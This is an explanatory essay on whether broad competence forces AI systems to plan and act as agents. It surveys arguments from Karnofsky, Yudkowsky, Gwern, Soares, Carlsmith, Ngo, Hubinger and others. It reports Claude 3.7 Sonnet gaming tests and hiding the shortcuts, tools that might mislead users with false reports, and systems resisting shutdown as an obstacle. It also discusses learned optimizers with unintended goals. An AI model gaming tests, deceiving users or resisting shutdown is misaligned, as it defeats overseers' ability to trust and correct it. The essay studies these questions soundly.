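# Does broad competence force AI systems to use judgment and act as agents?

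## What would it mean for breadth to force agency on an AI system?

*Broad competence* means good performance on many different kinds of task, including some that nobody prepared the system for. A chess program lacks it, while a language model that drafts letters, corrects code and explains a tax form has a good deal of it. An *agent* is a system that chooses a series of actions to bring about an outcome and adjusts as results come in.

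Researchers disagree about whether broad competence requires agency. Some expect that a system able to do enough different things will have to plan, decide cases that no rule covers and pursue goals, because nothing simpler could do so much. Others think that many narrow tools could together do the same work, an idea Eric Drexler developed at length in 2019. Much of the worry about losing control of AI concerns systems that plan toward goals, so it matters whether making AI broadly useful means building such systems.

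### A clinic run by services, then by a planner

A small medical clinic with two doctors, a nurse, three exam rooms and about forty appointments a day could use a few AI services for most of its routine front-office work. An *AI service* is a system that performs a bounded task on request and then stops. A booking service looks up how long a type of visit takes and offers the free times. A billing service turns the doctor's notes into a claim for the insurer. A reminder service texts each patient the day before. The clinic also needs an *orchestrator*, the component or person that splits a job among services, passes work between them and combines their results. On ordinary days, the orchestrator can be a short script that schedules a reminder when a booking goes through and starts a bill when a visit ends.

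Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, calls an arrangement like this a "workflow", because predefined code paths connect the models and tools. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own steps and chooses its own tools. The clinic would have an agent if the script were replaced with one system that could read the calendar, message patients, phone other practices and call on the three services, and that was instructed to get today's patients seen. The system would predict the results of each option and choose the one with the best predicted result. On an ordinary day nobody would notice much difference, except perhaps a higher bill. According to Anthropic, agents cost more and their errors can compound, while workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks.

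Then a pipe bursts overnight and floods two of the three rooms. The day's list includes an infant with a high fever, a man whose surgical wound has started to leak, and about thirty-eight people with routine visits. The booking service keeps offering times in the flooded rooms. If the clinic charges for missed appointments, the billing service charges the patients the nurse turned away. Every service has done its task correctly, but the planner can move the routine visits to next week, ask the practice down the road for a room, and call the two urgent patients first.

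### Five abilities that often pass for one

Calling the planner "smarter" lumps together at least five abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Flexible response requires the least. The booking service gives a new patient forty minutes and a repeat prescription ten, so its output varies sensibly with its input. It does this by *habit*, which is a response, built in or learned from past success, that a system gives without predicting its consequences. Habits can be enough for a range of useful behavior. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a spot on a coral reef to anchor. They add that the more an animal's responses are built in, the less it can adapt when circumstances change. Lassiter and Bent (2026),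 in *Defining AI Agents*, report the same weakness in "reactive" software, which runs on condition-action rules and can act only in situations that somebody anticipated.

A *world model* is information inside a system that predicts the result of each action in each situation. If s<sub>t</sub> is the current situation and a<sub>t</sub> is the action, the model is a function f that gives the next situation, s<sub>t+1</sub> = f(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a world model for business records that consists of a readable list of rules. Each rule pairs a condition with the change that follows. For example, editing the quantity on an order line also changes the total. The completed list is used to answer questions. A clinic could similarly have a simulator that predicts that one more patient at 10:40 will put the afternoon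 25 minutes behind. The simulator only makes the prediction, and the receptionist decides whether to fit the patient in.

*Planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of alternatives. The simplest planner combines the world model with a score V for how good a situation is, and picks the action a that makes V(f(s, a)) highest. To plan further ahead, it applies f repeatedly and scores the situation at the end of each sequence of actions. A habit goes straight from situation to action without making these predictions. A scheduler that tries a thousand orderings of the day's appointments, predicts the waiting time under each and returns the best one is planning. It is also a service, since it stops once it has returned the schedule, so a service can plan. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an analysis of how advanced AI might escape human control,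 allows that a system can plan when it has a task and have no objective the rest of the time. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request has planned, in this sense, only if it also used predicted consequences to choose its own output.

*Open-ended judgment* is deciding what to do where no rule, instruction or practiced case settles it. On the morning of the flood, the clinic has one dry room and two urgent patients. The scheduler can't choose between them because its score counts minutes of waiting and has no way to weigh a fever against a wound. Ordinary office work often requires judgment too. A mother phones to ask when her seventeen-year-old's appointment is, and the daughter has asked for privacy. A patient answers a billing text with a line that could be a joke or a suicide threat. Which cases need judgment depends on what people have prepared for. Once the clinic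 writes a flood procedure, staff can handle much of the next flood by following it. A rule such as "when in doubt, call the manager" covers every odd case, but it leaves the judgment to a person.

Finally, a *standing goal* is an aim that a system keeps pursuing across tasks. The planner would have one if, after the flood, it kept trying to reduce missed appointments in every later booking, bill and phone call without being asked. But a system can use excellent judgment without a standing goal, for example by answering a single question about who should get the dry room and then stopping.

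Which of these abilities make a system an "agent" is partly a matter of definition, and the choice of definition can settle by accident whether breadth forces agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a standard textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. By that definition even a motion-sensitive light switch is an agent, so the claim that breadth brings agency becomes empty. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, instead requires forethought, intention and self-reflection. She holds that current machines lack these, so on her definition no amount of breadth has yet produced an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of four dimensions of agency, alongside autonomy, causal effect on the environment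 and complexity of goals. A broader system therefore scores as more agentic partly by definition, but because they score each dimension separately, one can still ask whether the four rise together.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers something closer to a test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If reminder texts began to make patients stay at home, an agent would stop sending them, but the fixed reminder service would continue. The test separates agents from fixed responders, but probably not systems that plan from systems that learn habits by trial and error, since the latter would also stop sending the texts after enough missed appointments.

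### How selection and training produce designs

An ability can turn up in a system though nobody designed it. It happened in animals, and it may be happening in neural networks.

Natural selection occurs when animals of one species differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some animals leave more offspring than others. The traits behind that difference become more common with each generation. *Selection pressure* is whatever makes some designs survive in preference to others, such as a hard winter for an animal or a scoring rule for a neural network. Selection involves no foresight, and the animals it produces need not have any either. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, which looks like planning, but the habit could spread just because squirrels that buried nuts outlived those that did not. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists squirrels among the cases that an argument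 from the usefulness of planning might get wrong. A varied way of life might require foresight, because fixed habits would fail more often. Biologists can look for this effect by comparing *generalist species*, which use a wide range of foods or habitats, such as raccoons, with *specialist species*, which use a narrow range, such as koalas.

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. Training repeats one step many times: run the network on some examples, measure the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In text prediction, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word probability p, the error is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. Imitation applies the same calculation to recorded behavior, so that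 the network learns to predict, for example, what a skilled receptionist did in each situation. Reinforcement learning doesn't use a recorded answer. The network acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. In all three methods, the developers choose the data and the scoring but don't specify the procedure that develops inside the network.

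Reinforcement learning methods differ in how much planning the designers build in. In *model-free learning*, a system learns which actions lead to reward without being given a separate model of the world to plan with. A clinic system trained this way would go through many thousands of simulated days and keep the responses that got patients seen. MuZero, a game-playing program, instead learns a model of the game and uses it to plan its moves. "Model-free" describes only what the designers build in. A network trained that way might still form a world model in its weights, and researchers would need an experiment to find out whether it had.

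Selection and training both favor whatever gets better results. When a habit and a plan give the same results, the one that takes fewer resources to run or is easier to learn will tend to prevail, and that is often the habit. The case for expecting planning in broad systems therefore depends on unfamiliar situations being common and important enough that planning gets better results than habit.

### Three versions of the claim

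"Breadth forces agency" can mean that breadth requires agency, that training for breadth tends to produce agency, or that people who want breadth choose to build agents. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

Breadth requires agency if no other design works. That is a claim about every possible system, so a record of successful agents cannot establish it. A mathematical proof could, provided that its assumptions fit real tasks. A system that covered the whole range as well as an agent would, with no planning in the parts or the whole, would refute the claim. The no-planning condition is hard to meet. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes a chief executive's strategic work split among several systems. One proposes plans, another forecasts earnings under each, another predicts whether human judges would find the plan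 legal and ethical, and another breaks it into tasks. None of them is trying to raise the company's long-term earnings, but together they plan for it. Similarly, if the clinic's three services and a human receptionist get through the flood, the receptionist did the judging, and the case shows only that AI can do without judgment where a person supplies it. A fair test has to include the orchestrator and count how often people step in.

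Training could tend to produce agency even if breadth does not require it. Broad systems without planning may be possible, but training may hardly ever find them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* compares this to making tables: if the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, people who want tables will get flammable ones, even though they would have paid as much for tables that do not burn. Experiments could test whether breadth leads to planning by training some networks on few kinds of task and others on many, holding size, quantity of data and training method constant, and checking for planning in both behavior and internal computation. The controls matter because if planning appeared only in networks that had reinforcement learning on long tasks, the training method would be a likelier cause than breadth.

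The evidence for the version about choice is what developers build and the reasons they give. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but often fail to anticipate a situation. Anthropic generally favors judgment, and sees the best case for firm rules where, among other things, errors would have severe consequences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, similarly aims for models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Both companies made these decisions with an alternative in view. The decisions also lend a little support to the requirement version, since both companies evidently believe that instructions cannot cover every situation.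 However, neither company asks for a standing goal in these passages, and a preference for judgment is weaker evidence than a finding that nothing else works. Developers also do not always want an agent. Anthropic advises them to find the simplest solution possible, and says that a single call to a language model, with some retrieved information and examples, is usually enough for many applications.

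If breadth requires agency, people who want broad AI have to accept agents. If training merely tends to produce agency, a different kind of training might avoid it. If builders choose to make agents, prices or laws could lead them to choose differently.

All of this depends on keeping a system's breadth apart from its way of choosing actions. Crossing the two gives four kinds of system:

| | Does not plan | Plans |
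|---|---|---|
| **Narrow competence** | | |
| **Broad competence** | | |

The most informative cells are the lower left, a broad system that does not plan, and the upper right, a narrow system that plans. The first would be direct evidence against the requirement version. The second would show that planning can arise without breadth, so finding planning in a broad system would not by itself show that breadth produced it.

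## Why do some researchers expect broad AI systems to become agents?

In 2012 GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small research group. The institute expected advanced AI to maximize a numerical goal and hoped to make that goal a good one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), objected that the institute had assumed, without argument, that such an AI would be an agent. He proposed an alternative he called a tool, and much of the later case for expecting agency grew out of replies to him.

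### A tool that reports instead of acting

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ask for another route or ignore them all. In his account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation,

a* = argmax<sub>a</sub> P(a, D),

which finds the action a that makes some quantity P largest, given the data D. An agent then carries out a*. A tool displays a*, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. The argument goes:

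1. Intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring each one before acting.
2. If programmers can separate the scoring from the acting, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.
3. Nearly all software can already run this way, and it keeps overtaking people in new domains.
4. Therefore a broadly intelligent tool is possible, and people should expect advanced AI to take that form by default.

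If this is right, broad competence does not require agency. Karnofsky's tool still plans, but it does not act, and it has no goal left after it displays its answer.

Karnofsky said he was not highly confident that scoring options can always be separated from acting on them, and neural networks make this more doubtful. A network trained by trial and error may go straight from a situation to an action, without producing a list of scored options to display. Its operators could still send the output to a screen instead of a motor, but they would get a recommendation without reasons.

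Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that giving reasons is hard. The full reason for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which a useful tool has to shorten. To choose a good explanation, it would have to model the listener and predict what each explanation would lead them to believe. Reporting then becomes a second planning problem, in which the tool acts on the user. If the tool is scored only on outcomes, the highest-scoring report might be a false one that steers the user toward a good result.

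In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute the best policy, print it with a fixed routine that maximizes nothing, and answer questions about its effects. The program would contain no instructions for carrying out the policy, and people would adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that every action has a huge number of effects, and the routine must pick out the ones people care about. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might erase everyone's music, and a routine without the information that people value music could leave that out. Karnofsky thought developers had repeatedly solved such problems. Google Maps, for example, shows drivers what they need to know without reasoning the way a driver does.

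Yudkowsky seems right about problems where nobody knows in advance which effects will matter, and those are the problems that require broad competence. However, his argument shows only that a tool would plan about the user while it produces one report. It doesn't show that the tool would have a goal that lasts beyond the report, and he left open whether a planning tool might be the best design.

Yudkowsky had a stronger case against the words "by default". Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People just notice the software that waits for approval. Developers ask for human advice when it is worth the trouble, which Yudkowsky thought it usually isn't. This supports the version of the claim that says people will choose to build agents.

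### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed the point about cost into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument has three main premises. First, a process that waits for a person's approval cannot run much faster than the person. Second, as AI improves, the person corrects fewer mistakes and causes a larger share of the delay. Third, customers mostly want a result, such as arriving at their destination, rather than advice on how to get it. Gwern concludes that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want".

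The premise about speed rests on Amdahl's law. If the person accounts for a fraction h of the time, and the rest of the process becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k),

which can never exceed 1/h. A trading firm whose human overseer causes half the delay can therefore at most double its speed. The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI gets better. Suppose the AI takes ten minutes over a job and a reviewer takes ten more. Dropping the reviewer halves the time. Once the AI needs only one minute, dropping the reviewer cuts the job from eleven minutes to one.

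Human reviewers can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games by about 2007, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

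Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Reviewers may also have more to do than the chess example suggests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes an economics paper that considers an economy where machines do most of the work, and people's ability to control and benefit from that work depends on how well they monitor and verify it. That gives firms a reason to accept the delay caused by review, but it doesn't shorten the delay.

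This seems like a strong argument about what people will choose to build, but none of its premises is about breadth. A trading program that buys and sells without approval can be narrow and run on fixed rules. Removing the overseer lets the program act on its own, but doesn't give it the ability to plan or a standing goal. Breadth matters only where the person being replaced was supplying judgment. For example, a clinic could replace its receptionist with a script on ordinary days, but to get through a flood without the receptionist, it would need a replacement that can decide who gets the dry room.

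### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern puts more weight on another argument, that agents will also be more intelligent:

1. Some data, experiments and steps of computation are far more informative than others.
2. A system that chooses among them will learn more from the same resources than a system that takes whatever comes.
3. Choosing them is a kind of action, and the methods that train systems to act can also train them to choose well.
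4. Therefore the best agents will probably beat the best tools, even at answering questions.

In a simple example from statistics, a hospital has 100 patients with whom to estimate the average recovery time under each of two treatments. The standard deviation of recovery times is one day under the first treatment and three days under the second. The variance of an average is σ²/n, so an even split gives a total variance of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20. Putting 25 patients on the first treatment and 75 on the second gives 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16. An even split would need 125 patients to reach the same variance. Gwern notes that gains of 50% or more are possible, and finds the same advantage inside neural networks, where "attention mechanisms" concentrate computation on the parts of an input that matter most.

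These gains are real, but "action" has a very broad meaning in this argument. The hospital can get its better split from a formula that assigns patients in proportion to the spread observed so far. An attention mechanism calculates how much weight to give each part of an input. Neither the formula nor the mechanism has to plan, so both could be routines inside an AI service. Planning is more likely to help when experiments are expensive and each one depends on the last, as in a long research project.

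Karnofsky had already considered whether a tool's need for data would make it an agent. He suggested that the tool could treat its data as fixed, or use a short list of safe ways to collect more. For anything else, it could tell its users what to collect and why. That would work, but the tool would have to wait for its users, so much of the agent's advantage is speed.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can. If T is the set of policies open to a tool and A the set open to an agent, then T is contained in A, and

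max<sub>π∈A</sub> U(π) ≥ max<sub>π∈T</sub> U(π),

where U measures performance. This is correct, but "≥" allows the two to be equal. Showing that breadth requires agency would take a strict inequality, and Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent. The proof also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

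The argument about intelligence therefore fits the training version best, because training will tend to favor systems that choose their own data if doing so improves their results. Choosing data doesn't lead to a standing goal, since a system can choose data for one question and stop when it has the answer. One contributor to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 discussion, credited Karnofsky with foreseeing generative AI and Gwern with foreseeing the rush to turn it into agents.

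### Obstacles and wanting

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the dangers of advanced AI, based his argument on long tasks. For Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. The definition leaves out feelings and inner workings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to. The argument is:

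1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that wanders off toward a new target at each obstacle will not reliably finish.
3. A system that does reliably finish must therefore keep returning to its target, whatever gets in the way.
4. That is wanting, in the behaviorist sense, so systems that are good at long tasks will want things.

Soares calls this almost tautological, and it is hard to deny given his definition. It supports the requirement version for long tasks, but not for broad competence. A system could be good at ten thousand kinds of short task and rarely have to recover from a setback. Soares's example of wanting in existing AI comes from a very narrow task, chess, where a program steers toward checkmate however its opponent moves.

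Some experimental evidence fits the claim. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) compares AI agents' scores on simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability with their scores on SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-Bench at r = 0.95, and three other tests correlated above 0.8. These results are preliminary and could partly reflect stronger models doing better at most things. They also concern persistence within a task, and provide little evidence about whether an aim continues afterward.

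Soares separately claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system's target need not be the one people trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it gave them desires for things like food, warmth and friends, and humans went on to invent birth control. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more recent example. It says that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got software to pass its tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and that users reported it hid these shortcuts. This is good evidence that training can produce the wrong target, although the target in this case, passing the tests, was still part of the assigned job.

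Soares then goes further, writing that people who try to shut such a system down become one more obstacle for it to overcome. This does not follow from the definition. A planner that gets today's patients seen despite a flood "wants" that outcome, but by evening it may have nothing left to pursue. It would resist being switched off only if its target took priority over an order to stop. The target would also have to outlast the task for the planner to resist after the last patient has gone home.

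Some commenters on the essay objected that the target may be in the request rather than in the system. Suppose a manager asks a language model every morning how best to achieve X, follows the advice, and reports back in the evening. Together they get around obstacles, so as a pair they "want" X. But the manager can ask about Y tomorrow, and the model may help just as well. The manager has to keep asking, because no plan made at the start can cover every surprise, just as a chess program can't list all its moves before the game. Waiting for the manager slows the work, so a company might be tempted to let the model continue by itself.

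A later reviewer of the essay adds that a system could pursue a long-term goal and also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when the two conflict. People often do this. The reviewer also points out that developers could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, despite the economic pressure to build them.

### Planning as a by-product

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that training could produce planning that developers did not intend and may not be able to detect. Training favors whatever works, so it may favor planning even on tasks that don't seem to call for it. A system that predicts text, for example, might do better if it planned which lines of reasoning to pursue. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, which selected only for reproduction and still produced animals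 that plan.

Carlsmith also gives what may be the best reply. People often claim that machines will need a certain ability to do a task because humans use it, and he thinks such claims have quite a poor track record. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft, uses complex and flexible strategies. One might have expected this to require high-level planning, but Carlsmith considered it an open question whether AlphaStar weighs long-term consequences.

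Carlsmith puts more weight on a simpler argument, that planning is very useful. Many valuable tasks, such as running scientific experiments or selling a new product, involve getting a particular result in an unfamiliar situation with few chances for trial and error. He thinks such tasks either require planning or benefit a lot from it. If they only benefit, people would still have a reason to build planners, but it would remain unproved that the tasks require them. He says he would be substantially comforted if planners with a broad understanding of the world turned out not to be uniquely useful. The by-product argument also depends on planning being useful.

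Carlsmith mostly avoids inferring standing goals from planning, since he allows for systems that plan only when they have a task. He treats whether planners would seek power as a separate question that needs its own argument.

### General skills and the service model

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two ways to get broad competence. Developers can train a system on each task separately, or they can train it in general skills that transfer to new tasks. Carlsmith, drawing on Ngo, builds an argument from this:

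1. Many useful tasks, perhaps most, come with little training data.
2. The best way to cover a wide range of tasks may therefore be a system that can learn new ones from very little data.
3. The best way to make such a system may be to train a planner in a rich environment, such as a simulated world with many competing agents, and then adapt it to particular jobs.
4. Broad systems may therefore be planners, even if few of their jobs require planning.

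This argument again supports the training version. It links planning to breadth more directly than the other arguments do, because a developer could avoid the problem by training a separate system for each task. Its weakest premise is that general skills come most easily from training planners. Carlsmith mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a possible example of general training followed by adaptation. But GPT-3 learned its general skills by predicting text, not by pursuing outcomes in a simulated world. So developers can train general skills without setting out to train a planner, though a text predictor might still learn to plan as a by-product.

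In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) discusses Drexler's idea that many AI services could together do the work of a general agent. Ngo argues that it's harder to make sure more powerful services are safe, but that weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo gives three reasons for expecting that combining services would be difficult. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services need similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient. Finally, an orchestrator that handles unfamiliar jobs would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out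 complex plans over long periods.

These arguments are about efficiency, so they support the training and choice versions but don't prove the requirement version. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the orchestrator out of bounded services. If so, their disagreement is about how well such a design would compete. Ngo also accepts much of Drexler's argument. He expects services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does nearly everything better than people, and he thinks a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

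Ngo describes how a standing goal might appear. In his scenario, once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It merges its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts, and it may well give that system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. But the company supplies that goal, and it could instead ask the same system to plan next quarter's budget and then stop.

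## What does theory say a system needs in order to do many tasks?

Ngo and Carlsmith suspect that general skills are easier to learn than a separate solution for every task, and that training for them may produce systems that plan. Other researchers have tried to make that guess more precise by comparing the resources needed to store answers with those needed to work them out, and by proving what information a system must hold if it can reach enough goals.

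### Stored answers and search

The simplest way to handle many situations is to store an answer for each one. Suppose the clinic describes its morning with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the second doctor is in. A table with an action for every combination has 2<sup>20</sup> rows, a little over a million. Each further fact doubles the table, and a second goal, such as closing early, needs its own table. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that such a table is infeasible in any complex setting, and a system using one can only interpolate naively when given a new kind of goal. A planner instead needs a world model, a score and a search procedure. The search procedure stays the same length even if the world model grows with the clinic.

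In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use this difference to make an argument about training. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Such a search is close to planning. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights. If training finds a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a "mesa-optimizer".

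One of their examples is a network that has to get through a single, very long maze. It could store every turn, or it could contain a short routine that finds a path through any maze. If training favors short programs, it might find the routine, even though the network has only seen one maze. This compression argument applies only where cases have something in common. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, searching ahead using rules of thumb, works in all of them. A classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress. Tic-tac-toe is so small that simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

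Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of what happens as environments become more varied. They measure "optimization power" in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. The model has four quantities:

- P is the power that training applies in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of environments, each of which needs a completely different policy.
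- x is the power that the trained network applies by itself in each environment.
- f(x) is the power that training must spend to produce a network capable of x.

The rest of the training power, P − f(x), goes into tuning the network's policy for particular environments, so it has to be split N ways. The network's own search doesn't have to be split, because it runs afresh in whatever environment the network meets. If training maximizes the total power applied in each environment, it selects

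x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

An extra bit of search is therefore worthwhile if it requires fewer than N bits of training. Suppose, for illustration, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Environments (N) | Network's own search (x*) | Tuning per environment | Total | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
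| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With one environment, nearly all the work can be done in advance during training, but with 200, the best approach is to use all of the training to build a network that searches.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that no two environments share a solution. Suppose a delivery robot can get from any of 20 places to any other. There are 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, ordered lists of ten stops, but the robot could serve all of them with 400 habits, one for each pair of current place and next stop, if it kept track of its position on the list. N therefore counts only tasks with nothing in common, so a broad system might face a huge number of tasks with a fairly small N.

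The model also leaves out the computation needed to run the search. If developers penalize slow answers, training favors systems that have learned rules of thumb beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues add that training changes weights a little at a time, and half a search routine may bring no benefit, so training may never produce a complete one. The system's design also affects whether it learns to search. A system that learns a separate output for every input, as a table does, will never search, while one that can save intermediate results can learn to do so more easily.

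If the model is roughly right, training each system on only a few kinds of task may help avoid planners, because it keeps N small. Hubinger and colleagues mention that building many AI services could do this while perhaps remaining competitive. The compression argument is therefore about what training tends to produce, and doesn't show that broad competence requires planning.

### A search procedure for any goal

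John Wentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that search can be efficient, which would make the computation it requires less of an obstacle. His example is a man whose jobs over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad before Christmas. The man did most of these jobs only once, and did them decently. Wentworth infers that people have a general procedure that takes in a problem and returns a plan.

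A system can speed up its search for a plan by ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the answer to guide the rest of the search. Computer scientists call this "problem relaxation". Generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones would be far too slow. Somebody with a full calendar who needs groceries, for example, first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. The same method works in very different areas, such as mazes, where ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a useful guide to where to explore first.

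Wentworth also observes that rules of thumb depend more on a person's circumstances than on the goal. "Find the free hour first" works for scheduling meetings, exercise and trips to the movies, so a system can learn it once and reuse it. A search procedure can also call itself to solve parts of a problem. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split into one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and one from Sacramento to Seattle, and a procedure that accepts any start and end can find both. Wentworth concludes that training on varied problems should favor one compact, reusable search procedure that takes its goal as an input.

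Wentworth sees this as a reason to expect "agent-like internal structure". A system with such a procedure would plan, but its goal would come from outside and could change every time. That would suit an AI service, which is given a new goal with each request, at least as well as it would suit an agent with a standing goal.

The weakest premise is that training favors compact procedures. Wentworth argues that a procedure that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more of a network's possible settings will implement it. Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that common training methods favor small weights, which isn't the same as favoring short programs. He added that people can shrink a model like GPT-3 by perhaps a factor of two before its performance drops sharply, so most of its weights seem to affect performance. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suspected that favoring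 small weights may be nearly the same as favoring short programs. Vendrov still became more inclined to expect search inside networks, because he found the point about general methods for producing rules of thumb convincing.

Thane Ruthenis offered an argument that doesn't need the premise about compactness. Real environments keep producing situations that no system could have memorized a response to. If failure in them is fatal, a system is under direct pressure to solve new problems. Wentworth agreed that the essay was missing this argument. It is probably the better one, though it depends on how often such situations come up in training and how heavily training penalizes failure.

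Neither argument shows what a given network will learn. *Searching for Search*, an essay on the same question, says that researchers lack a clear idea of what "search" is and know very little about which algorithms to expect in neural networks. Experiments have since found planning in some networks, but theory alone did not establish that they would plan.

### What long goals reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a firmer result in *General agents contain world models* (2025), though it concerns world models, not planning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behavior could emerge without any internal representation of it. A theorem from 1970 showed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This does not rule out Brooks's proposal because, as Richens and colleagues point out, the "model" in that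 theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in every situation.

The setting is a world with a finite number of states. When an agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability P<sub>ss′</sub>(a), and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Given the same history and goal, it always returns the same action.

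A goal consists of steps such as "be in this state next" or "reach this state eventually". Steps can form a sequence, and a goal can allow a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have the goal of either repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or finding an engineer. Two numbers describe how competent the agent is:

- The *goal depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence the agent has to handle.
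- The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof shows how to infer the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that a patient will turn up after getting a reminder text. The observer can't look inside the clinic's system, but can give it goals and watch its first action.

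1. The observer offers a choice between two incompatible goals. The system can switch on a green light and then have at most k of the next 50 reminded patients turn up, or it can switch on a red light and then have more than k turn up.
2. The color of the light commits the system to one of these goals.
3. When k is low, "more than k" is much easier to achieve, so a competent system must choose red. When k is high, it must choose green.
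4. The observer raises k one step at a time until the choice changes. For a perfect policy, this happens at about the median number of patients who turn up, which is close to 50P.
5. Dividing by 50 gives an estimate of P.

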